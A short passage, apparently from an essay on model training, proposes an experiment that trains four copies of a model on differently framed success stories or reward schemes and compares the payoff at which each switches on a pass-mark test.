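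An experimenter could use the same approach with stories about success. They would train one copy of the model on stories written to praise people most when they had nearly failed, and a second on accounts of the same events written to praise only the results. A third copy could instead get extra reward for solving hard problems, and a fourth the same reward for every right answer. All four would then take the pass-mark test. If the first copy switched at a higher payoff than the second, human writing could be a source of the premium. If the third switched at a higher payoff than the fourth, the difficulty term in its reward would be the likely cause.
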